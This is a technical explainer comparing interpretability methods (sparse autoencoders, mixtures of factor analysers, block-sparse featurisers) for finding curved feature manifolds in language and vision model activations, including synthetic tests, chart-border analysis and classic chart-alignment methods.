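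The design also requires each manifold to have a small linear span, which the additive mixture of manifolds does not assume. A curve that twists through six dimensions, as the character count does in Claude 3.5 Haiku, doesn't fit in a block with three axes. Fel and colleagues expect spans to be small in trained networks. Large spans would cause interference, because features that are active together can stay fully separate only if their spans add up to no more dimensions than the activation has.

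### A test with known ingredients

To compare these models, Fel and colleagues generated data from the additive mixture of manifolds itself. They used 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were straight segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. They centred each shape on the origin, scaled it to the same typical size and gave it a random orientation. Each data point was the sum of four points, one from each of four randomly chosen features, with no noise added. They used 300,000 data points for training and 100,000 for evaluation.

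The spans of all the features add up to about 237 dimensions, so they have to overlap in a space of 128. This makes the test harder in one respect than the earlier one by Bhalla and colleagues, in which every span could have had its own dimensions. The test is also very hard for a mixture, because at least 97% of the 10.7 million possible sets of four features never occur in the training data.

The researchers matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present. They then measured how well this block alone reproduced the feature's contribution m, using

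R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²,

where m̂ is the block's contribution, m̄ is the average of m, and the sums run over the data points that contain the feature. A score of 1 is perfect. For the SAE, which has no blocks, they used as many of its best-fitting latents as the feature's span has dimensions. They also calculated an oracle score by telling a least-squares fit which subspaces were active. Each model had the best settings from a search.

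| Model | Mean R² as designed | Mean R² after repair |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Block-sparse featurisers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| Oracle | 0.99 | |

The SAE's latents could take negative strengths in this test, so two of them would have been enough to represent a circle. Its low score therefore comes from spreading features over too many latents, not from needing a separate latent for each end of an axis. A single latent can also fully represent a straight segment, and half of the features were segments, so the SAE may have done even worse on the curved ones than it did on average.

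A rough calculation suggests why the MFA scored so low. If an activation contains four equally strong features and one component gets all the responsibility, each feature's own component gets it about a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the feature's contributions are lost, which would give an R² of about 0.25. The measured R² of 0.38 is somewhat higher, perhaps because features vary in strength or because components combine parts of several features. Even with all its components together, the MFA explained only 47% of the variance in the data.

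### Repairing MFA and SMixAE

The repair for the MFA keeps its learned subspaces and changes how they combine. Fel and colleagues selected the k subspaces that best fit each activation and solved for the coordinates in all of them together by least squares. Further training was optional. In the earlier example, the Tuesday and March axes would then contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2), which add up to the correct (2, 2).

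When subspaces overlap, it is important to fit their coordinates together. Suppose the Tuesday and March directions are 60 degrees apart and each feature contributes a length of 2. Projecting the activation onto each direction separately gives 3, because each projection includes part of the other feature. Adding the two projections would make the reconstruction 50% too long, while a joint fit recovers 2 and 2.

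The increase from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that an MFA can learn useful subspaces for individual features even when its training data are sums of features. Much of the loss occurs afterwards, when the model selects between those subspaces. But the repaired version is no longer a mixture, because it doesn't assign probabilities to activations or components. Fel and colleagues describe it as a heuristic rather than a coherent model.

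It also uses only the loadings, not the centroids. This has little effect in this test, where every shape is centred on the origin, but it would be a problem for real activations. The centroid of a Tuesday component contains the average of everything else present in its activations. The centroid of a March component contains a similar average, so adding the two would count this background twice. A proper additive version of factor analysis would have to separate the background from the features, which Fel and colleagues leave to future work.

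SMixAE already combines experts, but Francel had noted that it still did poorly on this kind of data. Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU so that the model treats positive and negative values alike, and they selected the k largest blocks for each activation instead of across a batch. These changes raised its score from 0.71 to 0.85.

Their explanation is that the leaky ReLU restricts each expert to part of its subspace. This is only partly convincing, because SMixAE applies it before computing the local coordinates, which can still be negative. The two changes were also tested together, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. Selecting a fixed number of blocks for every activation may help simply because every data point in the test contains exactly four features. Real activations probably vary in how many features they carry, and selection across a batch can adapt to that.

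### Blocks that split or merge features

Block-sparse featurisers also did less well in a later test by another group. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports an R² of 0.77 for the Grassmannian version on similar data, compared with 0.36 for an SAE of the same size. The 0.77 is well below the range of 0.93 to 0.97, possibly because the later test's main comparison used one fixed set of settings (256 blocks with three axes each and k = 4).

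Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to between 0.60 and 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the same grouping methods reached only 0.41 to 0.59, because they rely on which latents are active together and can combine two separate features into one group. The block-sparse model still scored 0.77. This is a practical advantage for language, where features such as days and months often appear in the same text.

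The lower score came partly from features that had split across two blocks. Each block held different axes of the same shape, rather than different regions of it as the latents of an SAE do. For example, one block might contain the plane in which a helix turns and another the direction in which it rises. Both blocks started to learn the feature at about the same time, and training then pushed them apart until they were nearly perpendicular. Using fewer or more blocks didn't prevent the splitting. But across ten different random starts, every feature ended up in a single block at least once.

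A new selection rule, Tournament Top-K, reduces the splitting. It goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. If two blocks keep competing and their overlap grows, the one that has won more often takes the feature permanently. On the data with correlated features, the rule raised the share of manifolds that the model recovered well from 77% to 90%.

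Blocks can also merge unrelated features. When every block had three axes, some blocks contained up to three separate straight features. Someone who looked only at such a block might mistake its contents for a three-dimensional manifold. Using blocks of different sizes should prevent this, but training failed to match them to the right features. Larger blocks tend to have larger norms, so they were selected too often. After a correction for size, one-dimensional blocks were selected too often instead.

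### Are real activations sums?

Fel and colleagues generated their test data with an additive model, so an additive model should be expected to win. The data also match their design in that every shape has a small span and is centred on the origin, there is no noise, and the number of active features never changes. A test on data drawn from separate Gaussian clusters would favour an MFA. The results show what each model fails to capture if activations are sums of manifolds, which Fel and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

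They also compared models on real activations from DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, by measuring the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Block codes have an advantage because one label switches on several axes. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while naming 48 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 497. After counting the bits for the coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary, the Grassmannian version needed fewer bits than the SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. Because an SAE is also an additive model, this result favours blocks over single directions but gives little evidence about whether a sum fits better than a mixture.

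A more direct check would be to compare the average activations for each combination of day and month. If the contributions of day and month simply add, changing March to April should shift the activation by the same vector on a Tuesday as on a Friday. All 84 averages would then follow from one starting point and 17 differences, six for the days and 11 for the months. Any departure from these predicted averages would measure how strongly the two features interact.

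There is some evidence of this kind for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues found the common shift across all seven days that a sum of context and weekday would produce. But this finding covers only one concept and doesn't show that the many other features in an activation combine the same way.

Fel and colleagues suspect that the block sparsity in their model would fit language or video poorly if applied directly, because features there may form hierarchies or depend on what came earlier in the sequence. A block for "weekday" that is active or inactive on each token independently cannot represent either kind of structure.

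## Do charts fitted to a network keep a concept in one piece?

In the language models that researchers have tested, many concepts spread over several neighbouring charts. Most of the evidence comes from 12 MFAs that Shafran and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components each. They used layers 6 and 18 in Gemma and layers 8 and 22 in Llama, which are about one third and two thirds of the way through each model.

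### Broad and narrow components

To find out what a component represents, the team collected 25 pieces of text whose activations had a high likelihood under that component. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then labelled the component as narrow or broad. A narrow component covers the same token or phrase almost every time, while a broad one covers many tokens that share a theme. In Llama, for example, one narrow component centres on the word "National", and one broad component covers genres of film and television.

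Three human annotators agreed perfectly with one another and with GPT-5-mini on a test set of 29 components. The task was easy, because the instructions told them to choose "narrow" whenever the token was the same. The size of the main sample is unclear, because the paper gives it as both 250 components from every MFA and 600 in total, but 12 MFAs with 250 components each would make 3,000.

Increasing the number of components (K) made more of them narrow in both models. The shift was large in Gemma, but most of Llama's components were still broad at K = 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning, perhaps because the two models differ in normalisation and attention.

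This difference matters for a concept such as the day of the week, whose seven values are seven different tokens. Narrow components would give each day its own chart, while a broad component could hold all seven. The weekdays might therefore share one component in Llama but be split among several in Gemma, and adding components would make a split more likely. This is only a prediction, because the team measured components in general and did not track where the weekdays fell.

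### What varies inside a component

The team also labelled the two ends of each loading separately, using the 12 texts with the largest coordinates along it and the 12 with the smallest. They called an end semantic if its texts shared a meaning that would survive paraphrasing, and syntactic if its texts shared a form, such as capital letters, punctuation or a position in the sentence.

Broad components had more semantic loadings, and narrow ones had more syntactic loadings. Semantic loadings became more common as K increased, even though a larger K produces more narrow components. The loadings must therefore have become more semantic within at least one of the two types. One possible explanation is that little can vary within a one-word component except the context.

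In the "National" component, for example, adding one loading to an activation made words such as "Register" and "Historic" more probable. A second loading promoted "League", "Football" and "Hockey", and a third promoted "Commission" and "Congress". In the broad component for genres, separate loadings promoted words related to fantasy, television series and detective stories.

These labels are less reliable than those for whole components. On 58 loadings, the average agreement between human annotators was κ = 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If annotators used both labels equally often, they would agree about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. GPT-5-mini agreed with the humans somewhat more than they agreed with each other (κ = 0.44), so it is a reasonable substitute for a human annotator, but the distinction is hard to apply. The loadings are also only one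 of many equally good sets of axes for the same subspace.

The genre component shows that a chart can hold several values of a concept together. Its axes describe how the values differ, which a single SAE latent cannot do. But genres have no natural order, so this example doesn't show whether a chart can hold a whole curve.

### Concepts that spread over neighbouring components

Components with nearby centroids often have related meanings. Shafran and colleagues linked each component to those with the nearest centroids and followed the links outwards from chosen starting points. They found one neighbourhood that covers emotions, with separate components for happiness, surprise and others.

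To measure how common this is, they took 670 components from the MFAs with K = 8,000, found the three nearest neighbours of each, and asked GPT-5-mini how many of the three shared the component's theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of components, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. They interpret this to mean that concepts often extend across several components.

For 39% of components, no neighbour shared the theme. One neighbour did for 25%, two did for 16%, and all three did for the remaining 20% or so. On average, 39% of neighbours shared the theme. If every neighbour had this same chance independently, only 23% of components would have no matching neighbour and only 6% would have three. Some components therefore seem to lie deep inside a large themed neighbourhood, while others have no related component nearby.

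The 39% without a matching neighbour may still each contain only part of a concept. The rest could be in the fourth-nearest component, or further away because its texts also differ in some other way.

The figures could also overstate how often concepts break up. The team prompted GPT-5-mini to count a neighbour as a match if its theme was clearly related, adding "Do not require exact same concept." Components for weekdays and for months might therefore match even though neither concept has broken up. The team also didn't report how often randomly chosen components share a theme, which would show how much of the 61% is due to closeness. The result is good evidence that related components lie near one another, but weaker evidence that a single concept has split.

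### Why this resembles tiling

When a concept splits across components, the result closely resembles the shattering that Bhalla and colleagues described in SAEs. One component usually receives nearly all the responsibility for an activation, so two components of the same concept are almost never active together.

Regrouping the pieces is in one respect harder for an MFA than for an SAE. The Ising method relies on which latents are active together and which exclude each other. In an MFA, all components exclude each other, whether or not they represent the same concept, so this pattern doesn't show which ones to group. The grouping has to rely on the distances between centroids instead.

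Bhalla and colleagues worked out when distances are enough. Suppose that a set of points samples several manifolds so closely that every point is within ε of a manifold and every part of a manifold is within ε of a point. Suppose also that different manifolds are at least δ apart, with δ much larger than ε. If one links every pair of points closer than some distance r, where

2ε < r < δ − 2ε,

then each connected group of points corresponds to exactly one manifold. Linking each component to its three nearest neighbours does not have this property, because every component has three nearest neighbours even if they are all far away.

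The result also requires each point to belong to a single manifold, which fails when an activation carries several features. Suppose weekdays and months lie on two circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, and each of the 84 combinations has its own component. Changing the month by one moves the centroid by 0.52, while changing the day by one moves it by 0.87. The three nearest neighbours of "Tuesday in March" are then "Tuesday in February", "Tuesday in April" and a Monday or Wednesday in March. GPT-5-mini would probably classify all three as sharing the theme of dates. But following the links between neighbours reaches all 84 components, and no subset of them represents the weekday circle alone.

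Bhalla and colleagues proved a general version of this for methods that cover activations with points. If two features lie in perpendicular subspaces, every point that covers their sums lies at least m − ε from the first feature's manifold, where m is the size of the second feature's smallest contribution. In the example, every centroid is at distance 1 from the weekday circle because the centroid also contains a month. The proof concerns points without axes, but it applies equally to the centroids of an MFA.

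### How accurately the charts reconstruct activations

Shafran and colleagues measured reconstruction error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. They compared their MFAs with K-means, which replaces each activation with the nearest of K centroids, and with two public sets of SAEs, Gemma Scope (about 65,000 latents) and Llama Scope (about 131,000). The table gives the mean squared error per entry of the activation vector. Activations have different sizes at different layers, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

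| Model and layer | SAE | MFA 1K | MFA 8K | MFA 32K | K-means 1K | K-means 8K | K-means 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

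The paper says that SAEs have lower error "across all settings", but in its own results the MFA has lower error in four of the 12 comparisons: all three sizes at Llama's layer 8 and the largest size at Gemma's layer 18.

The MFA's lead at Llama's layer 8 probably reflects a problem with the SAE rather than a strength of the MFA, because the SAE does worse there than K-means with only 1,000 centroids. An SAE with 131,000 latents should easily beat K-means at that size, so either this SAE is unusually poor on these activations or something went wrong in applying it. The result at Gemma's layer 18 is more believable, but the margin is under 3%.

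Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger gap in favour of SAEs. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, their MFA explained about 55% of the variance, while their SAEs explained 84% to 96%. The MFA's error was at least 2.8 times as large as the SAEs', compared with 1.2 to 1.7 times at layer 22 in the table. Bhalla and colleagues trained their own SAEs instead of using public ones, which may account for some of the difference. Overall, SAEs usually reconstruct activations better, as expected given that they can choose a different combination of directions for every activation.

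At every layer, 1,000 charts with ten axes each do at least as well as 32,000 K-means centroids, which have no axes, and they use about a third as many stored vectors (11,000 instead of 32,000). Much of the variation inside a region therefore lies along a few directions.

But these numbers also suggest that most of the remaining error does not come from curvature. On a curved manifold, the squared error of flat charts falls faster than that of centroids as pieces are added. If activations lay on a ten-dimensional manifold, using 32 times as many pieces should double the ratio of centroid error to chart error. In the table, the ratio of K-means error to MFA error stays between 1.3 and 1.5 at every size. This is probably because activations within a region vary in far more than ten directions, as they would if each one were a sum of many features. Adding charts would then do little to reduce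 the error, however closely they followed each curve.

### How much of the reconstruction people can interpret

An MFA describes an activation mainly by a centroid and an offset along that component's axes, while an SAE uses many latents. To compare how understandable these parts are, Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method and computed an interpretability fraction,

IF = (total length of the interpretable parts) / (total length of all parts),

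where the length of a part is the length of the vector that it adds to the reconstruction. The average was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

With 50 activations each, chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The labelling procedures are a bigger concern, because they were different for the two methods:

- For a centroid, the team generated a description from the component's most likely texts, as in their study of broad and narrow components.
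- For an offset, graduate students judged whether the activation shared a concept with its ten nearest neighbours in the component that was absent or much weaker in the ten most distant points.
- For an SAE latent, a language model judged whether an existing description from Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents, was relevant to the token and its context. Its agreement with human annotators was κ = 0.61.

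An SAE latent therefore had to match a ready-made description, while an offset only had to place the activation among similar ones. These descriptions come from the texts on which each latent is most active, and may fit poorly on texts where the latent is only weakly active. Applying the neighbour test to groups of SAE latents would give a fairer comparison.

Weighting by length also favours a method with few parts. Suppose an SAE uses one interpretable latent with length 7 and 49 uninterpretable ones with length 1, all perpendicular. The first latent accounts for half of the reconstruction's squared length (49 out of 98), but the interpretability fraction is only 7/56, or 0.125. The weighting doesn't fully explain the low score, because the team also reports that about 75% of active latents were uninterpretable by simple count, nearly the same result as weighting by length.

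For an MFA, the weighting can overstate the centroid's contribution. Activations at a given layer usually share a large average, which is part of every centroid and counts as interpretable whenever the centroid's description fits. An SAE can hold the same average in its offset c, which the fraction excludes.

A high fraction also doesn't show that the description is informative, since an MFA with a single component described as "text" would have an interpretable centroid. The fraction also covers only what a method reconstructs, so it doesn't penalize an MFA for leaving out variation, some of which an SAE would represent with latents that are hard to explain. The result does support the narrower claim that an MFA gives a short description whose two parts people can usually understand.

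### One block for every curve orientation

The clearest example of a curved feature that stays whole comes from a vision model, where a block captures it rather than a chart. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014, has neurons that respond to curved lines at particular orientations. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the history of these curve detectors in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied the neurons in 2020 and found that each specialises in one orientation. In 2024, Liv Gorton used SAEs to find detectors for orientations that no neuron covered. The SAE latents filled most of the gaps, but each still responded to only a narrow range of angles.

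Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian block-sparse featuriser with 16 axes per block on the same model and showed it artificial images of a curve rotated from 0 to 360 degrees. A single block was active at every angle, and its coordinates changed continuously as the curve turned. So the neurons and SAE latents had been covering pieces of one closed loop.

To describe the loop's shape, the team wrote the block's contribution at angle θ as a sum of waves,

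m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where m₀ is the average contribution and p_ω and q_ω are vectors. Each ω is called a harmonic and has its own plane, in which the contribution goes round ω times as the curve turns once. The first harmonic held 59% of the variance, the second 18% and the third 12%. The second is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which explains why some of the known neurons respond to both.

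Any closed loop can be written as a sum of waves, so the higher harmonics could have been an artefact. To check, the team kept only the first harmonic of the input, replaced the rest with noise of the same strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each held 0.04% of the variance, so in the real data they must come from the network. InceptionV1's own response contains even more of the higher harmonics, with only 44% of the variance in the first, so the block simplifies the loop somewhat.

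The block succeeded partly because it was large. A curve's orientation is a single number, but three harmonics need six axes. If each harmonic's variance is split evenly between its two axes, a block with three axes could hold only about 68% of the loop's variance. The ten axes of Shafran and colleagues' components would be enough for the three leading harmonics, but we don't know whether an MFA would have kept the loop whole, because Fel and colleagues did not fit one to InceptionV1.

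The curve block also shows that stable rank, a common measure of dimension, can mislead. A block's stable rank is its total variance divided by the variance along its largest axis. In the vision model DINOv3, the average stable rank was between two and four even for blocks with 16 axes, and the team takes this as the typical dimension of a concept. The curve block's stable rank is only about 3.4, but its three main harmonics span six dimensions. A low stable rank therefore doesn't mean that a block or chart with three axes would hold the whole feature.

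The evidence from InceptionV1 covers only one feature, and the artificial images varied only in orientation. In a photograph, other features could take its place among the active blocks. But the result isn't unique to curves. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found a block that follows how much sunlight reaches an object. When they moved the sun around each of 12 computer-generated objects, the block's norm tracked the measured brightness at every height of the sun. Here the norm represents both how bright the object is and whether the feature is present, so a weak response could mean either dim light or no clear lighting at all.

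### A tile, a chart and a block on the same circle

To compare these three kinds of unit, suppose that a feature lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and that its value is the angle. One model covers the circle with eight SAE latents spaced 45 degrees apart, one active at a time. Another uses eight charts with one axis each. A third uses one block with two axes in the circle's plane.

| Test | Tile | Chart | Block |
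|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: does one unit show that the feature is present? | only on its own eighth | only on its own eighth | yes, through its norm |
| Local coordinates: does the unit show where the value lies? | distance from the middle at best, not the side | yes, within its eighth | yes, everywhere |
| Links: does the model record which pieces are neighbours? | no | no | not needed |
| Continuity: does the description change smoothly with the angle? | no, the reconstruction jumps by 0.71 | the reconstruction jumps by only 0.04, but the coordinate changes sign | yes |
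| One object: does a single unit hold the whole feature? | no | no, unless it has more axes | yes |

No single tile or chart shows that the feature is present, so a person would have to check all eight. Several tiles or blocks can be active together, but charts can't show that two features are present at once because their responsibilities sum to 1.

A chart improves most on a tile through its local coordinates. A tile gives the same strength, 0.98, for points 10 degrees to the left and right of its direction. A strength of 0.95 could mean either a full-strength feature 18 degrees away or a feature at 95% strength in the centre. For the first two points, the chart's coordinate is +0.17 on one side and −0.17 on the other, and it stays at 0 when a feature in the centre weakens.

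An SAE can recover the position if two neighbouring latents are active at once, because the ratio of their strengths then determines the angle. But this works only for someone who already knows that the two latents belong together.

Neither model stores which pieces are neighbours. The distances between chart centroids show this, but on this circle the directions of the latents give exactly the same order. The advantage of charts is that each chart's axis also points roughly towards its neighbours. On this circle, the line from one centroid to the next is only 22.5 degrees from the axis, whereas an unrelated direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular to it. The neighbourhood graph of Shafran and colleagues uses only the distances between centroids, not the axes.

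At a border between two charts, the reconstruction hardly changes, but the coordinate jumps from +0.38 to −0.38 and now refers to a different axis. Someone who watched only the coordinate would see a sudden change where the feature changed smoothly. Neighbouring tiles that can be active together avoid this problem because one fades out as the other takes over, and the block avoids it because it has no internal border.

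A chart with two axes could also hold the whole circle, but training for likelihood often favours splitting it across several charts, while a penalty on active blocks does not favour splitting. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one MFA component can represent a whole concept. For each of several concepts, it takes the single best component and measures whether that component covers all the concept's values (completeness) and nothing else (exclusivity).

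The block does best on all five tests, but this example suits it because the circle is flat and centred on the origin, so it fits in two axes. Several charts might describe positions more accurately than one block if the curve spans more dimensions than the block has axes.

Unlike a tile, a chart has its own centre and axes, which give an activation's position within the chart's region and the directions in which the feature continues. But a fitted MFA does not identify which other charts belong to the same feature, or convert a position on one chart into a position on the next. An MFA that splits a curved feature therefore produces more informative pieces than an SAE does, but it does not join them into one feature.

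## What happens to interpretation where two charts meet?

At a border between two charts, the local coordinates can jump or change direction even though the feature changes smoothly. In the earlier example, eight one-axis charts cover a circle of radius 1. Chart 1 is centred at 0 degrees and chart 2 at 45 degrees, so they meet at 22.5 degrees. A point at angle θ has the coordinate sin(θ − φ) on a chart centred at angle φ. If the circle represents the time of day, with midnight at 0 degrees and 15 degrees to the hour, each chart covers three hours and the first border falls at 1:30.

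| Time | Angle | Chart | Coordinate, both axes pointing forwards | Coordinate, chart 2's axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1:00 | 15° | 1 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| 1:28 | 22° | 1 | +0.37 | +0.37 |
| 1:32 | 23° | 2 | −0.37 | +0.37 |
| 2:00 | 30° | 2 | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| 3:00 | 45° | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When both axes point forwards in time, the coordinate drops from +0.38 to −0.38 at the border. This drop is the full width of a chart, so someone reading only the coordinate would conclude that the time had changed by three hours, when it had changed by a few minutes.

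When chart 2's axis is reversed, the coordinate rises until 1:30 and then falls, so 1:00 and 2:00 have the same value. This error is harder to notice than a jump because the coordinate looks continuous.

Both cases occur in practice, because the data don't determine which way an axis points. If each of the eight axes is equally likely to point either way, all eight point the same way in only 2 of the 256 possible combinations. Charts with ten axes each can differ by any rotation. Roweis, Saul and Hinton (2001), in *Global Coordination of Local Linear Models*, warned that the coordinates of an ordinary MFA therefore "change unpredictably as one traverses connected paths on the manifold".

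The units can change at a border too. An MFA measures each coordinate in units of its loading's length, which is about 0.22 here, so the jump is from about +1.7 to −1.7. A chart that covered a shorter arc would have a shorter loading and therefore a smaller unit.

### Why borders are usually sharp

The log-odds between two components is the logarithm of the ratio of their responsibilities. Bayes' rule gives both responsibilities the same denominator, which cancels and leaves

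log(r₁/r₂) = log(π₁/π₂) − ½ log(|C₁|/|C₂|) − ½(D₁² − D₂²),

where Dₖ² = (x − μₖ)ᵀCₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ) is the squared distance from the centroid, scaled by the component's variances. If the two components share all the responsibility, log-odds of 0 mean an even split, 2.2 means that component 1 has 90%, and 4.6 means 99%.

With equal shares and the same covariance C, this simplifies to

(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀC⁻¹(x − ½(μ₁ + μ₂)).

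The border is then flat and lies midway between the centroids. For activations from component 1, the log-odds have mean Δ²/2 and variance Δ², where Δ² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀC⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) is the scaled squared distance between the centroids.

This distance adds up over dimensions. Suppose the centroids differ by only 0.1 standard deviations in each dimension and the dimensions vary independently. In two dimensions, the average log-odds are 0.01, which is almost an even split. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, they are 20.5, which leaves the other component about a billionth of the responsibility. Only 0.2% of activations then have a responsibility between 0.1 and 0.9. If the centroids differ by 0.2 standard deviations per dimension, fewer than one in a billion do. Tang and colleagues relied on this effect when they assigned each data point only to its most probable component.

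A high-dimensional space makes the border between two components sharper only if they differ in many dimensions, because the dimensions in which they agree cancel out. If charts 1 and 2 differ only in the plane of the circle and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the responsibility of chart 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 9 degrees, or 37 minutes. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same drop takes about 3 degrees.

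Neighbouring components in a language model probably also differ in the contexts their activations typically come from. If chart 1 was fitted mostly to email and chart 2 mostly to news, the type of text would also affect the log-odds. An email that mentions 1:40 could then be assigned to chart 1, and a news story that mentions 1:20 to chart 2. The border may therefore be at a different time of day in different contexts, and a sharp border is not evidence that the feature itself changes sharply there.

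### What decides where a border falls

Each term in the log-odds can move the border. The first term depends on how common the components are. If chart 1 had ten times the share of chart 2 and nothing else changed, the border would move about 5 degrees, or 20 minutes, towards chart 2.

Covariance can have a larger effect. For example, two components on a line might have equal shares, one centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The border between them is at 0.28 instead of halfway. A second border is at −0.53, and below it the wider component again has most of the responsibility. The wider component's region therefore has two separate parts, one on each side of the narrow component's region. Someone who interpreted the wider component from its most typical activations would miss the part below −0.53.

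The number of components also affects where the borders fall. If the model has 16 arcs instead of eight and one is still centred at midnight, 1:30 becomes the centre of a chart rather than a border. The starting point of training affects which of many equally good arrangements the model reaches.

None of these is related to the concept's meaning. Times just before 1:30 don't differ in kind from times just after it, so a label such as "shortly after midnight" for chart 1 would describe the partition more than the network.

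The exception is a border that falls in a gap between clusters. For the seven weekday clusters that Gupta and colleagues found, a border between Tuesday and Wednesday matches a real separation in the data. Its exact position still means little, because it could move anywhere within the gap without reassigning any observed activation.

### Blending two charts

An MFA's overall reconstruction is continuous at a border because the model weights each chart's reconstruction by that chart's responsibility. At 22.5 degrees, the lines of charts 1 and 2 both pass slightly outside the circle, and each chart's reconstruction is 0.051 from the true point (ignoring the shrinkage of the coordinates). The two reconstructions are 0.039 apart, and their average is 0.047 from the true point, slightly closer than either alone.

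The two coordinates of 1:30 cannot be blended in the same way. The average of +0.38 and −0.38 is 0, which is the coordinate of midnight on chart 1 and of 3:00 on chart 2, and neither time is close to 1:30.

The dictionary form of an MFA has a related problem. It stores each coordinate multiplied by its responsibility, so different points can have the same entry for a chart. At the border, the entry for chart 1 is ½ × 0.38 = 0.19, which is also the entry for a point at 11 degrees that belongs entirely to chart 1. Dividing the entry by the responsibility recovers the coordinate.

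### Joining charts into one coordinate system

In the early 2000s, researchers developed several ways to give a set of charts a shared coordinate system. Three of them add a map to each chart,

g = Sₖz + oₖ,

where z is the local coordinate, g is the global coordinate, Sₖ is a matrix that stretches or turns the axes and oₖ is an offset. On the circle, S = 1 for every chart and an offset of 0.77 between neighbours would work. Both charts then give the border the global coordinate 0.38, and the jump disappears. If chart 2's axis is reversed, S₂ = −1 corrects it.

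Roweis and colleagues learned these maps together with the MFA. A data point that two components both explain receives a global coordinate from each. If the two disagree, the probability distribution of g has two peaks. The method penalises this by maximising

Σₙ log p(xₙ) − λ Σₙ KL(Qₙ ‖ Pₙ).

Here Pₙ is the model's distribution over g and k for data point n, and Qₙ is the closest distribution in which g has a single Gaussian peak and does not depend on k. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Training alternates between finding the best Qₙ for each point and updating the charts and their maps. The weight λ balances fitting the data against aligning the charts, and the team arbitrarily set it to 1.

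The method used 64 charts and two global coordinates to arrange 2,000 video frames of one person's face by pose and expression. But training can stop at a local optimum, and the team called a good starting point crucial. They got theirs from locally linear embedding (LLE), which assigns global coordinates directly to data points. They also assumed that the manifold can be flattened without stretching, which is possible for a cylinder that has been cut open but not for a sphere.

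Teh and Roweis (2002), in *Automatic Alignment of Local Representations*, instead aligned a mixture after training. Their algorithm, locally linear coordination, has three steps:

1. For each data point, find the weights wₙₘ (summing to 1) with which its nearest neighbours best reconstruct it.
2. Write its global coordinate as the blend gₙ = Σₖ rₖ(xₙ)(Sₖẑₖ + oₖ).
3. Choose all the maps at once to minimise Σₙ ‖gₙ − Σₘ wₙₘgₘ‖², with the global coordinates constrained to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated.

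The constraint rules out the trivial solution that places every point at zero. Because gₙ is linear in the unknown maps, the problem reduces to finding eigenvectors and has no local optima. The matrices have one row per centroid and one per axis. The largest experiment, on handwritten eights, used 50 components with six axes each, so its matrices had 350 rows. An MFA with 8,000 components and ten axes each would need 88,000 rows, and finding nearest neighbours among its activations would also take a lot of computation.

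Roweis and colleagues had already pointed out that aligning charts afterwards cannot fix one that noise has made point across the manifold instead of along it, because no map of its coordinates can recover the missing direction. Teh and Roweis also found poor reconstructions at the edges of their map of faces, where the model had to extrapolate beyond its training images.

Brand (2003), in *Charting a manifold*, addressed the misaligned charts directly. The method uses a prior that favours neighbouring charts whose axes span similar subspaces, which keeps a chart parallel to the manifold even where noise dominates locally. It then chooses the maps that minimise

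Σₙ Σⱼ≠ₖ rⱼ(xₙ)rₖ(xₙ) ‖(Sⱼzⱼ + oⱼ) − (Sₖzₖ + oₖ)‖².

Both steps have exact solutions. On 400 noisy points from a curled and twisted sheet, the method recovered the sheet without folds, while LLE and another standard method, Isomap, folded it. However, the result depends on the number of charts and on an estimate of how far the data stay approximately flat around each point. Brand flattened a fishbowl-shaped surface with 500 charts, but using fewer produced maps that folded the bowl.

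Brand's method and that of Roweis and colleagues learn from points that two charts share, and there are few such points when responsibilities are sharp. In Brand's formula, a point split evenly between two charts has a weight of 0.25, while a point with responsibilities of nearly 1 and one billionth has a weight of about one billionth. An MFA with 8,000 components trained on 100 million activations has about 12,500 activations per component. If 0.2% of these are near the border with a particular neighbor, about 25 are available to align the two charts. Each map between ten-axis charts has 110 unknown numbers, so fitting it requires at least 11 shared points, and more if the activations are noisy. With the larger centroid differences above, there would be no shared points.

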